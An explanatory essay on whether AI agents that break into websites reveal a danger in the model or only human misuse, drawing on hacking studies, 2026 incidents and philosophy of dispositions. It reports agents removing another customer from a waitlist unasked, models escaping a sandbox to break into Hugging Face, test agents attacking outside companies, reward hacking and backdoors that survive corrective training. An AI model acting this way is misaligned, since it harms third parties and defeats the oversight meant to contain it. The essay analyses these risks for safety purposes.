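# Whether an AI agent that hacks a website shows a danger in the AI itself or only misuse of a tool

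## What the dispute is about

An AI agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal. Since 2024, agents have broken into websites and other computer systems, sometimes because a person told them to and sometimes as a step in completing another task.

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a browser and told it to hack test websites they had set up. They did not tell it which weakness to look for, and it exploited 11 of the 15 weaknesses they tested.

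In 2026 an Australian named Andrew Bird said he had asked an agent running on Anthropic's Claude model to book gym classes that tended to fill up. He then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list, where he was fourth. According to The Indian Express (2026), the agent removed the customer at the top of the list, which Bird had not asked it to do, and could not put that person back when he told it to.

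Some observers think cases like Bird's show a hazard in the technology itself, while others attribute them to the goals and access people gave the AI and the safeguards they left out. The disagreement intensified in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, said in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong* that models will pursue a goal by any available means unless explicitly trained not to. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blamed the company for neglecting basic engineering practice and denied that the models had any autonomy or intent.

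Cappos was describing what models tend to do, and Khlaaf was describing what a company failed to do, so both could be right. "Intrinsic danger" and "only misuse" each cover several claims, and some claims on one side are compatible with some on the other. Separating them takes a little background on how agents work and how people test them.

### How an agent works

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To make an agent, a developer connects the model to an ordinary program that runs a loop. The program sends the model a goal, standing instructions and a list of the tools it can use. The model outputs a request to use one of them, such as to open a page or run a command. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which uses the result to choose its next action. The loop ends when the model outputs a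 signal that the task is finished or the program reaches a limit.

An agent's loop can run for minutes or for more than a day. In the experiment by Fang and colleagues, a successful hack took between 5 and 48 tool calls on average, depending on the weakness, and each attempt was limited to ten minutes. Anthropic (2026) reported that the Claude models that broke into outside companies' systems during tests worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run, and nobody typed anything to them during that time.

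A person states the goal and usually leaves the means open. In Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*, Loris Degioanni, the technology chief of the security company Sysdig, says that much of what looks like autonomy is an agent filling in blanks that people left in their instructions. How an agent can fill those blanks depends on the tools, credentials and network connections it has access to. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber-intelligence agency, wrote with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, treats this access as directly setting the level of risk.

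### Vulnerabilities, sandboxes and tests

Most websites have a part that the visitor sees and a part that runs on the owner's server, usually with a database behind it. The server has to check that each request comes from someone entitled to make it. A vulnerability is a mistake in the site that lets a visitor do something the owner did not intend, such as reading other people's records. The mistake can be as simple as a missing check. *AI Genie in the Wild*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), quotes a message in which the agent told Bird that the gym's booking system did not check whether a customer was cancelling somebody else's reservation.

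To measure hacking skill legally, researchers use a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching anything else. The sites in the 2024 study were complete, working websites in a sandbox. In a common exercise called capture-the-flag, the agent gets a fictional scenario, a target machine and the job of retrieving a hidden piece of data, the flag. Scoring is easy because it depends only on whether the agent produces the flag, not on how the agent got it.

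The word "sandbox" covers quite different degrees of isolation. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox that denied them internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately left internet access on in the evaluation covered by its *Incident Report* (2026), and the agents attacked outsiders without breaking out of anything. In the tests that Anthropic investigated, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. News reports have described all three cases as escapes, but only OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox.

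All three organisations had also switched off safeguards, the filters around a model that block harmful requests and actions. They did this because, if a filter stops an attack at the first step, testers learn how good the filter is but not what the model could do for someone who got round it. AISI wants to know what a capable human attacker could achieve with the model. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of general-purpose AI, requires signatories to give evaluators the model version with the fewest safety mitigations.

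The drawback of testing without external filters is that the results come from a configuration the public never gets. But switching off a filter does not undo a model's training, part of which aims to make the model respect limits without one. AISI had not thought it clearly necessary to tell models with such training to leave third parties alone.

### Rewards and written reasoning

Developers teach models to act as agents largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rates each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *CheatBench* (2026) credits this method with rapid advances in reasoning and problem-solving, but adds that high-scoring behaviour is not always what people wanted.

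Reward hacking means getting the score in a way the designers did not intend. The Australian guidance uses the related term specification gaming and gives the example of an agent meant to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates because they require a restart. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) connects this to break-ins, because a badly chosen score can lead to a failure of access control once an agent has tools and a network. If the answers to a test are on somebody else's server, an agent could pass by breaking into that server. A deployed agent like Bird's is not collecting a score, so the concern is that habits from training carry over. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) nonetheless classified the gym case as specification gaming.

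Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Investigators read it to learn why an agent took a step. This evidence is useful but incomplete, because models do not always write down everything that affects their choices. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on chains of thought in its first account of the Claude incidents.

### What "intrinsic danger" can mean

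The most modest claim is that the model is able to do harm if somebody directs it to. The 2024 study is evidence of this ability. Plenty of useful things are dangerous in this sense, and the claim would hold even if no agent ever took a harmful step unprompted. Bird himself gave a reason in a blog post why the ability might be intrinsic, rather than a feature somebody could leave out. A model that gets better at following the logic of large programs also gets better at finding their flaws, and he called these the same "cognitive machinery" applied to a different problem.

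A stronger claim is that the model does harm without anyone asking it to. This claim is about propensity. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) distinguishes capability, which is what models can do, from propensity, which is what they tend to choose. The European code also lists the two separately as sources of risk, and puts access to tools and the degree of human oversight in another list.

"Without anyone asking" means that nobody requested the harmful step, although Bird and the testers at OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic did set goals. The claim therefore does not require malice or a goal of the model's own. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task and used the word "recklessness" to mean a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of that task. Nor does the claim require that the behaviour be common, although its frequency matters a great deal in practice. *Reward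 Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* recounts an earlier experiment in which models tampered with their own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, under conditions that the researchers had constructed to permit it. This result shows that the behaviour exists, but it is a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

The strongest claim is that the model does harm even when its instructions set reasonable limits. This is difficult to judge mostly because people can disagree about what counts as reasonable. The prompts in Anthropic's tests did not state which systems the agent was permitted to touch, and AISI had not specifically told its agents to avoid deceiving people. Arguably, nobody should have to spell this out, since a human security tester would know not to attack a stranger's company. The European code gives some support to that view. Its list of propensities includes "lawlessness",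 which it defines partly as acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties a person in a similar position would have. Anyone who accepts that standard will count many more incidents under this claim than someone who insists on an explicit prohibition.

### What "only misuse" can mean

Misuse, in its plain sense, means that a person wanted the harm and used the model to cause it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from accidents. The summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute, lists malicious use and malfunctions as separate categories of risk, with possible loss of control under malfunctions. An intentional attack can still depend on the model's ability, so the person's guilt does not make the model irrelevant.

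People also say "misuse" when they mean carelessness, such as when somebody gave an agent more access than the job needed, left a gap in its instructions, or didn't supervise it. Strictly speaking, this is not misuse, since nobody directed the model to cause harm, but this explanation still places the fault with a person. Deliberate misuse and carelessness can occur together. In a scenario from the Australian guidance, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because someone carelessly gave it permission to do so.

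Calling the hack only misuse depends on a further claim, that the model added nothing of its own. On this view, the agent passes along what people put in, and talk of its choices is confused or a convenient excuse for the company that built it. Khlaaf's denial of autonomy and intent points toward this view. But a model could lack intent, in any sense that matters to a philosopher or a court, and still be more likely than another model to attack a stranger's server. A more practical test is to keep the goal, tools and access the same and change the model. If the behaviour changes too, the model contributed something.

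The dispute is between the claim that AI models do harm unasked and the claim that they contribute nothing of their own to the harm. Human carelessness and a model's harmful propensity can both play a part in the same incident. Anthropic asserts both about its own incidents, saying that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented them and that Claude should have behaved acceptably when the isolation failed.

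### Which evidence bears on which claim

Experiments in which researchers tell an agent to hack provide evidence about its ability, but they cannot show that it would hack without being told to. Reports of criminals and spies using agents provide evidence about intent and about whether that ability extends to real targets. They also provide evidence about how much of the work the model did, if they separate the model's part from the operator's.

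Incidents during security tests are harder to classify. The agents had been told to attack something, so the question is why they attacked the wrong thing, and because filters were missing or set-ups were faulty, carelessness is part of nearly every account. Break-ins during ordinary tasks are clearer evidence of harm nobody asked for, since nobody had mentioned hacking, but they tend to be less well documented. The gym case, for example, rests largely on what Bird and his agent reported.

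Researchers also test propensity directly. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives a model access to dangerous capabilities, so that lack of skill does not limit it, and then sends it messages that increase the pressure to finish the task. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) warns that a single propensity score depends on the mix of situations in the test and can conflate a model's inclinations with its skill or its refusal rules. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) objects to using a model's answers about what it would do as a measure of what it does when it has tools.

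Re-run experiments give the most direct evidence on whether a model does harm against reasonable instructions, and on the claim that the model adds nothing. Investigators restart a model from a point in a recorded incident with one thing changed, such as a clearer sign that the target is real or that nobody authorised the attack. If a plain warning stops the behaviour, poor instructions explain a good deal of it, and they explain less if the warning makes little difference. This evidence is limited because a re-run is a simulation, and a model may treat it as one.

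Training records can help show whether a danger is "intrinsic" to language models. If a developer could trace a harmful habit to particular training tasks and remove it, the danger in that model would have been real, but it would have come from how one company trained it and not from language models as such. Before any of this evidence comes in, theory can give reasons to expect one pattern or another, including reasons to think that pursuing almost any goal hard enough leads to trouble, but it can't establish how often harmful behavior occurs.

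## The arguments from theory: neutral tools, built-in hazards and shared causes

In philosophy, the neutrality thesis holds that technology has no moral value of its own and that only the ways people use it do. On this view, a knife is neither good nor bad in itself, whether a cook or a murderer uses it.

Explicit defences of the thesis are rare. The philosopher Sybren Heyndels names one clear exception, Joseph Pitt's 2014 article "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". Pitt accepts that people build things with ends in mind, but he argues that values are what move people to act and belong to people rather than to the things they build. In his view, nobody can find a value by examining a gun or a bridge.

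The neutrality argument is about values, so it can't settle the dispute over hacking by itself. A tool without values can still have hazardous properties, such as a knife's sharpness. To conclude that the model adds nothing of its own, one must also assume that the person using a tool determines what it does.

That premise is close to true of a knife but much less true of a system that chooses its own means. Andrew Bird, for instance, never told his agent to remove another customer from the waiting list. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) bases its argument against neutrality on such agents, which decide for themselves how to pursue a goal, and notes that most earlier arguments on the subject concerned technology without AI. It cites experiments in text-based games, where agents whose models represented moral values behaved more ethically than agents whose models did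 not. It concludes only that AI is not *necessarily* neutral, but that is enough to cast doubt on the premise. In an essay published by IEET, an institute for technology ethics, John Danaher contrasts guns, which make a particular kind of killing more likely, with autonomous weapons, which can kill by themselves.

A defender of neutrality can correctly point out that the agent's choice of means also came from people, the developers who trained it. But this only moves the human cause from the user to the developer, and a habit the model learned in training is still there when a customer uses it.

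### Designs with tendencies of their own

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner made the classic case against the idea that tools are neutral. He argued that a design can have effects before anybody uses it well or badly. His best-known example is a group of about two hundred overpasses on Long Island, some with as little as nine feet of clearance. According to Winner, the planner Robert Moses had them built low to keep out twelve-foot buses, and therefore the poor and Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport. Other scholars have since disputed that history.

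A less famous example in the same essay fits AI better, because nobody meant any harm. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that harvests tomatoes in one pass. It cost more than $50,000, so it only made sense on large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the machine had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner knew of no one who thought this was a plot. The machine favoured big growers because of its size and price, whatever its inventors or buyers wanted. If a developer rewards a model for finishing tasks and the model learns along the way to ignore other people's property, that would be an unintended tendency of the same sort.

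Winner then distinguished flexible technologies from intractable ones. A flexible technology could have been designed slightly differently and had quite different effects, so the important question is who chose the design and why. With an intractable technology, the important decision is whether to adopt it at all. His example is the atom bomb, which is so deadly that it needs a rigid chain of command under any kind of government. Winner also noticed that people shift between a stronger claim, that a technology requires a certain social arrangement, and a weaker one, that it is strongly compatible with that arrangement, as advocates of solar power said of solar power and democracy.

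Winner was writing about power and authority, not break-ins, but the distinction applies well here. If unasked-for hacking is a flexible feature of AI agents, another company's training or another set-up would avoid it, and the danger belongs to particular products. If it is intractable, any agent good enough to be useful will do it, and the only choice is whether to have such agents. Bird's remark about "cognitive machinery" is an argument that the *ability* to hack is intractable, not that the inclination is. Theory alone seems to support at most a claim of strong compatibility, meaning that training that rewards results makes the habit easy to acquire but not inevitable.

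Surroundings also matter in Winner's essay. A ship at sea may need a captain and an obedient crew, he wrote, but a ship parked at the dock needs only a caretaker. An agent with no network connection is similar to the docked ship.

### Fragile glass and padding

People often point out that an agent does nothing until somebody gives it a goal. This is correct, but it doesn't show that the danger lies only in how the agent is used. Philosophers use the word "disposition" for a property that appears only under certain conditions. The standard example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), is the fragility of a glass that would shatter if struck. That fragility is a property of the glass, even if nothing ever strikes it.

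On the simplest definition, an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C occurred. David Lewis proposed a more careful version in 1997, which requires the object to have some intrinsic property that, together with C, would cause it to do M. So the fact that an agent needs a prompt does not show that the hazard lies outside the model, just as the fact that a glass breaks only when knocked does not show that the glass is sturdy.

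Capability and propensity can both be described as dispositions with different triggers. An order to hack triggers the capability, while an ordinary task triggers the propensity when breaking in is one way to finish it. A person who says "it only did what the prompt triggered" hasn't said which kind of prompt it was, and so hasn't said which disposition the agent showed.

Even so, part of Pitt's view holds, because the badness still comes from people. *An ontological analysis of risk in Basic Formal Ontology* (2025) presents Grenier and Barton's proposal that a risk is a disposition whose results somebody does not want. On this account, the disposition belongs to the object and exists whatever anyone thinks of it, but it counts as a risk only in relation to a person's desires. An ability to find flaws in websites is welcome to an owner who has ordered a security check, but it is a risk to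 everyone else.

A glass wrapped in packing material would not break if struck, yet most people would still call it fragile. Philosophers call the packing a mask because it stops a knock from breaking the glass without changing the glass itself. *On Dispositional Masks* adds that bubble wrap masks a glass's fragility even if nobody ever drops it, so we cannot tell whether a mask is present from a record of what happened alone. The filters around a deployed model may work in the same way. A year without break-ins could mean that the model is harmless, that the filters work, or that the model never met a situation that would prompt it to break in.

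Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen reject this description. They hold that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without packing, but not disposed to break when struck. A company could similarly argue that its customers use a model combined with a filter, and that this combination does not attack anyone. Both descriptions fit the same facts, and the choice between them matters mainly when the packing might come off, as it does with AI models. OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic all removed safeguards for their tests, and criminals try to get round them.

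The case is harder when the restraint is inside the model, as when it has been trained to refuse. Philosophers disagree about whether something intrinsic to an object can mask one of its own dispositions, and engineers face a version of the same question when they ask whether training has removed a harmful habit or only covered it. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) recounts experiments from 2024 on models with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only on a particular trigger. The behaviour survived several kinds of corrective training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training against attempts to provoke it could even teach a model to hide it. The result shows that a model can behave well during a test and still have the disposition to misbehave, but because the experiments used backdoored models, it does not show that ordinary bad habits are equally hard to remove.

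The literature also has an example that fits the "only misuse" view. Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish near a man who hates styrofoam and tears the dish apart whenever he hears someone strike it. The dish itself is not fragile, because the man breaks it. Some attacks that involve AI could be similar, with a skilled operator making every important decision and the agent only relaying messages. To distinguish them from attacks that show a real disposition in the AI, one has to know which steps came from the model.

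### How odd the trigger is

The best reply to the argument from dispositions is that an object is not fragile merely because something can break it. Enough force will break a steel bar, but nobody calls steel fragile. Similarly, a researcher who spends a month constructing the one prompt that makes a model attack has learned very little about the danger to an ordinary user.

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman handle this by defining an object as disposed to do M in C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the cases where C holds. The packed glass still counts as fragile because it would break if struck in plenty of other ways, while the steel bar does not. The definition also allows for degrees, since one object is more disposed to break than another if it would break in a larger share of cases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it is difficult to make sense of the proportion.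 There are infinitely many possible cases, and somebody has to decide how much weight each gets.

Anyone who tests an AI agent faces this problem in practice, because the share of scenarios in which the agent attacks depends on which scenarios the tester wrote.

The steel-bar reply is weaker for AI agents than for steel, for two reasons. First, companies run the same model so many times that even a rare trigger can cause regular break-ins. If a trigger came up in one run out of 100,000 (an invented figure) and customers started a million runs a day, there would be ten break-ins daily. Second, some people look for the trigger on purpose, and an attacker who finds it can use it however rarely it comes up by chance. A strange trigger can therefore be good evidence that a model is open to misuse, but poor evidence that it is dangerous in ordinary use, such as when a customer asks it to book a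 gym class.

### Why "what share?" has no answer

When several factors were each necessary for an incident, there is no correct figure for how much of it was due to the model. The incident cannot be divided into, say, 70 per cent for the AI and 30 per cent for the missing filter.

Suppose an attack depended on four factors: the model was able and inclined to do it, the instructions left room for it, the network was open and no filter stopped it. If any one of these had been different, the attack would not have happened. By that test each factor accounts for all of the attack, and the four shares add up to 400 per cent. Asking for each factor's share is like asking how much of a field's area is due to its length and how much to its width. Some accounting conventions force the shares to add up to 100 per cent, but the answer then depends on the convention and on how finely someone divides the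 causes.

It is possible, however, to say how the probability of an attack changes when one factor varies and the others stay fixed. Let P(m, i, a, s) be the probability of an attack given a model m, instructions i, access a and safeguards s. Using model A instead of model B then changes this probability by P(A, i, a, s) − P(B, i, a, s).

The numbers in this table are invented. They are counts of the runs in which a hypothetical agent attacks an outside company during a security exercise.

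| Model | Instructions | Access | Safeguards | Attacks per 100 runs (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | vague | open internet | none | 40 |
| B | vague | open internet | none | 10 |
| A | list of permitted systems | open internet | none | 15 |
| A | vague | no connection | none | 0 |
| A | vague | open internet | filter | 4 |
| B | list of permitted systems | open internet | none | 9 |
| B | vague | no connection | none | 0 |

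When only one thing is changed from the top row, swapping the model prevents 30 attacks, clearer instructions prevent 25, cutting the connection prevents 40 and adding a filter prevents 36. These figures add up to 131, although there were only 40 attacks to prevent, which is the same problem with shares as before.

The effect of the model also depends on its instructions and network access. With vague instructions and an open network, A and B differ by 30 attacks. With a list of permitted systems they differ by 6, and with no connection they don't differ at all. An engineer who tested the two models only offline would therefore report that the choice of model made no difference. Likewise, better instructions make a large difference to model A and almost none to model B. An explanation such as "it was the instructions" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the model and what the model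 could reach.

In this imaginary case, several positions from the dispute are true at once. Leaving the connection open was a decisive human mistake, and better instructions would have helped. The model also contributed, since another model in the same position attacked a quarter as often. Even with an explicit list of what it could touch, model A attacked 15 times in 100, as the strongest version of "intrinsic danger" predicts. Who should pay for the damage is a separate question, and the law has its own rules for dividing the cost.

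Real comparisons are less clear-cut. The zeros hold only if a closed network stays closed, and OpenAI's models got out of one that was supposed to be closed. Measuring small rates also takes many runs. A tester who sees no attacks in 100 runs can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate is below about 3 per cent. Model B's lower rate is hard to interpret too, because a new model usually differs in skill as well as in inclination. B might attack less often because it declines to, or because it lacks the skill to get far enough to try.

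*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) describes experiments that put a model in a conflict it can resolve harmfully or harmlessly, though some responses do neither. In its formula, the probability of a harmful response is the probability that the model resolves the conflict at all, multiplied by the probability that a resolution is harmful. Break-ins can be split the same way. If model A reaches an outside system in 80 of 100 runs and attacks in half of those, it attacks 40 times. If model B reaches one in only 20 runs and also attacks in half, it attacks 10 times. B would look four times safer but would be just as likely to attack when it had the opportunity, so an upgrade that made it more skilful could bring it level with A.

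According to the paper, the formula holds for each prompt separately but can fail for averages over many prompts. If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 for one prompt and 0.1 and 0.9 for another, the harmful rate is 0.09 for both. But multiplying the average probabilities gives 0.25, nearly three times the actual rate.

### Where risk frameworks draw the line

Writers on AI policy have mostly stopped attributing harm to a single cause. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) wrote that the field sorted risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. They objected that people who sort risks this way consider only the last step before the harm, and proposed adding a structural perspective, which means also studying how incentives and competition made the harm likely. With an avalanche, they suggested,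 it may be more useful to ask why the slope got so steep than what set it off.

Their main example was the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. Someone who examined only the software, or only the last engineer to touch it, would have missed most of this.

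The table above also leaves out commercial pressure, which can affect several columns at once by leading companies to rush the training, loosen the instructions and leave the network open. Varying one factor at a time shows what would have stopped a particular attack, but not why three or four things were wrong at the same time.

Negligence is also hard to classify as either accident or misuse. In the online discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post about catastrophic risks from AI, one commenter placed negligent but unintended harm between the two. Another participant, Rohin Shah, thought that "accident" already implies blame when a company has deployed a product, and gave the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an example. If careful readers understand "accident" so differently, the word is not much help in deciding who or what was at fault.

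*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), whose 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, offered a more practical division. It recommended testing for dangerous capabilities separately from alignment, meaning whether a model is inclined to apply those capabilities harmfully. Its rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. The rule deliberately does not require proof of a harmful inclination, so a high score on a hacking test is enough to trigger precautions.

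*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research into AI "scheming", gives a reason to distinguish a model's capability for harm from its propensity for it. It accepts that the capability is a risk even without the propensity, but calls it a risk of a different order, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. This is reassuring only if the people giving the instructions can be trusted, since a fully compliant model would also obey a thief.

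Shevlane and colleagues seem to have seen this. Their list of things to check in an *alignment* evaluation includes whether the model resists malicious users who try to get at its dangerous capabilities. On that view, even deliberate misuse depends partly on the model's own dispositions, since one model will help a criminal where another refuses. An attack can therefore reflect both the user's intent and the model's willingness to help. They also advised testing models with and without added tools and filters, which helps separate the model's own dispositions from the effects of those additions. They expected alignment to be harder to evaluate than dangerous capabilities, because it requires assurance across a very wide range of settings. They left out structural risks, arguing that tests of a model reveal less about harms that depend so heavily on the world around it.

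Regulators have adopted much the same division. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) presents the code as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the signatories. The code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces online, has separate lists for capabilities, propensities and what it calls affordances, meaning the model's configuration and surroundings. The third list includes tool access, human oversight, weak infrastructure security and how easily someone could remove the model's guardrails.

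The third list also includes misusers. The chapter counts the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors as a feature of the surroundings, so it treats a criminal as a source of the risk *from the model* and not as an alternative explanation that rules out a danger in the model. Its glossary defines a source of risk as a factor that might give rise to risk alone or in combination with others, so there is no need to choose between the model and the misuser. The chapter is about harm on a very large scale, and a lost place in a gym class falls far below its threshold, but the way it sorts causes does not depend on scale.

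It also recommends something close to the one-factor test. Its suggested ways to show that an evaluation is sound include re-running it under different conditions and varying individual parts, such as the strength of the prompts or safeguards. Investigators did this when they re-ran some of the 2026 incidents.

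## Experiments in which agents were told to hack

In February 2024, the first website-hacking study, by Fang and colleagues, varied one factor at a time. The researchers tested different models in their agent against the same targets. They also kept the model the same and removed some of the help they had given it. Every agent was told to hack, so these comparisons measure skill, but they help separate the model's contribution from the researchers'.

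### Eleven vulnerabilities out of fifteen

The researchers set up 15 vulnerabilities on sandboxed websites and rated four easy, six medium and five hard. Each came with a goal, such as stealing private user information. The agent could use a browser, a command line and a tool for running short programs. It could also read six documents about web hacking from the public internet. The researchers had checked that none of them explained how to hack these particular sites.

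The researchers also wrote a detailed prompt. Agents had tended to abandon good approaches too early or get stuck on bad ones, so the prompt urged the agent to be creative, follow promising ideas to the end and try something new after a failure.

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and eight open models, which anyone can download. Each model got five tries at each vulnerability, with a limit of ten minutes per try. The researchers counted a vulnerability as cracked if at least one of the five tries worked, because an attacker only has to succeed once.

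GPT-4 exploited 11 of the 15 vulnerabilities (73.3 per cent) and succeeded in 32 of 75 individual attempts (42.7 per cent). GPT-3.5 exploited one vulnerability, and the open models exploited none.

GPT-4's two percentages are inconsistent with every vulnerability being equally hard for it. With a 42.7 per cent chance of success on each try, it would fail all five tries only about 6 per cent of the time (0.573 to the fifth power). It would have exploited about 94 per cent of the vulnerabilities, or 14 of the 15. The table compares its actual results with the average results expected if every vulnerability had been equally hard.

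| Successful tries out of five | Vulnerabilities, actual | Vulnerabilities, if all had equal chances |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.2 |

GPT-4 reliably exploited some vulnerabilities and consistently failed on others. Fang and colleagues suspected that the two it exploited every time are such common teaching examples that they appeared often in its training data. The 73 per cent is therefore closer to the share of tested vulnerabilities that GPT-4 could exploit than to its chance of getting into any given site. Five tries is also a small sample, since GPT-4 would fail all five about one time in twenty on a vulnerability with a true success rate of 45 per cent.

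The cost estimate has the same problem. An average run cost $4.19, which at a 42.7 per cent success rate comes to $9.81 per successful hack. The researchers estimated that a human analyst would cost about $80, assuming five attempts of 20 minutes each at $50 an hour. They stressed that all these figures were rough. If every run cost the average amount, a vulnerability that GPT-4 exploited one time in five would cost about $21 per success. The runs on the four vulnerabilities it never exploited also cost money but produced no successful hacks.

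Fang and colleagues also ran the GPT-4 agent on about 50 real websites, chosen because they looked old and possibly unmaintained. It found a vulnerability on one. The agent's success rate can't be calculated from this test, because nobody knows how many of the sites had a vulnerability to find. The vulnerable site recorded no personal information, so the researchers saw no concrete harm in the flaw. They looked for the creator's contact details to report it but couldn't find any. In their conclusion, they nonetheless call their results the first examples of concrete harm from frontier (the most advanced) models, which seems overstated.

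### How much of the work people did

When the researchers removed both the six documents and the detailed prompt, GPT-4's score fell from 73 per cent to 13 per cent, or two vulnerabilities out of 15. Removing either one stopped it from exploiting any of the hard vulnerabilities, and removing the documents lowered its score more than removing the prompt did. This result gives some support to the view that people contribute most to an AI attack, since the researchers chose the documents, wrote the encouraging prompt and gave the order.

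However, the help was generic. The documents were public, and the prompt did not identify each site's weakness. The help was also of little use without a capable model. The score fell from 73 per cent to zero when any of the open models replaced GPT-4, with the rest of the set-up kept as similar as the software allowed.

The researchers called this pattern a "scaling law", meaning that hacking ability grows with the size of the model. The open models don't fit it very well, since the best of them, OpenChat 3.5, was among the smallest. It attempted the correct attack in about a quarter of its tries but never completed one, because it could not adjust its approach to the website's responses. Some much larger open models failed at an earlier stage because they could not operate the tools properly.

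So swapping the models tested general competence as an agent as well as knowledge of hacking. GPT-4 may also have had a slight advantage, because the researchers ran OpenAI's models through OpenAI's own agent service and the others through a different company's. But the gap of 11 to 0 is too large for that alone to explain.

Removing the help lowered the success rate by 60 percentage points, and replacing GPT-4 with an open model lowered it by all 73. These effects add up to more than the original 73 points because most of the successes required both GPT-4 and the help, so the blame again can't be divided into shares. The comparison does show that the model contributes something of its own, at least in skill, since a thief using LLaMA-2, one of the open models, would have failed even with the same six documents and the same prompt.

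### What "autonomously" meant

The word "autonomously" in the study's title means that nobody helped the agent after it received its instructions. The researchers did tell it to hack, and they described their request as simply asking GPT-4 to hack the website.

The University of Illinois, where the researchers worked, soon published an article that missed this distinction. In *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites*, Adams (2024) wrote that the agent could hack into websites "without prompting". That is wrong, and it turns a result about ability into one about propensity.

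The study's one finding about behaviour is that GPT-4 followed the order to hack. Fang and colleagues noted that OpenAI's public service did not block the hacking at the time, which is evidence that a criminal could have used the model in the same way. Daniel Kang, the professor who led the group, later proposed a two-tier system, with a limited model for the public and a less restricted one for authorised developers. His proposal addresses misuse, but it would do little about a model that attacked someone while carrying out an innocent request from an authorised developer.

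### Published flaws, with and without a description

Two months later, in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) moved from purpose-built websites to flaws in real software. A one-day vulnerability is a flaw that has been disclosed but not yet fixed on a particular system. They reproduced 15 of these in a sandbox, including flaws in website plug-ins and in software for running other programs.

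When GPT-4 could read the public description of each flaw, it exploited 13 of the 15 (87 per cent) within five tries and succeeded in 40 per cent of single tries. GPT-3.5, eight open models and two widely used vulnerability scanners exploited none. When the researchers withheld the descriptions, GPT-4 identified the correct weakness in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one.

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are therefore separate skills, and in 2024 GPT-4 was much better at exploiting a flaw that somebody else had found. Whether the published description of the flaw counts as human direction is debatable. A person wrote it, but to warn the software's users, and any attacker can read it for free. Fang and colleagues estimated that each successful exploit cost $8.80, against $25 for a human expert. This saving is much smaller than the one in their first study.

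### The critics

Chris Rohlf, a security researcher, objected to both papers. In *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (2024), he argued that ordinary tools without AI had long been able to find and exploit the same kinds of weakness by trial and error. The February study did not compare GPT-4 with those tools, so nobody could tell whether GPT-4 gave an attacker any advantage. He also complained that the researchers had published neither their prompts nor details of the websites, and he considered finding one flaw in about 50 real sites a poor result.

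The missing comparison is a serious gap if the question is how much AI adds to what attackers could already do. The April study did include two scanners, but neither was a tool Rohlf had named. The researchers could not run the scanners on several of the flaws, and they acknowledged that such scanners can't carry out an exploit on their own.

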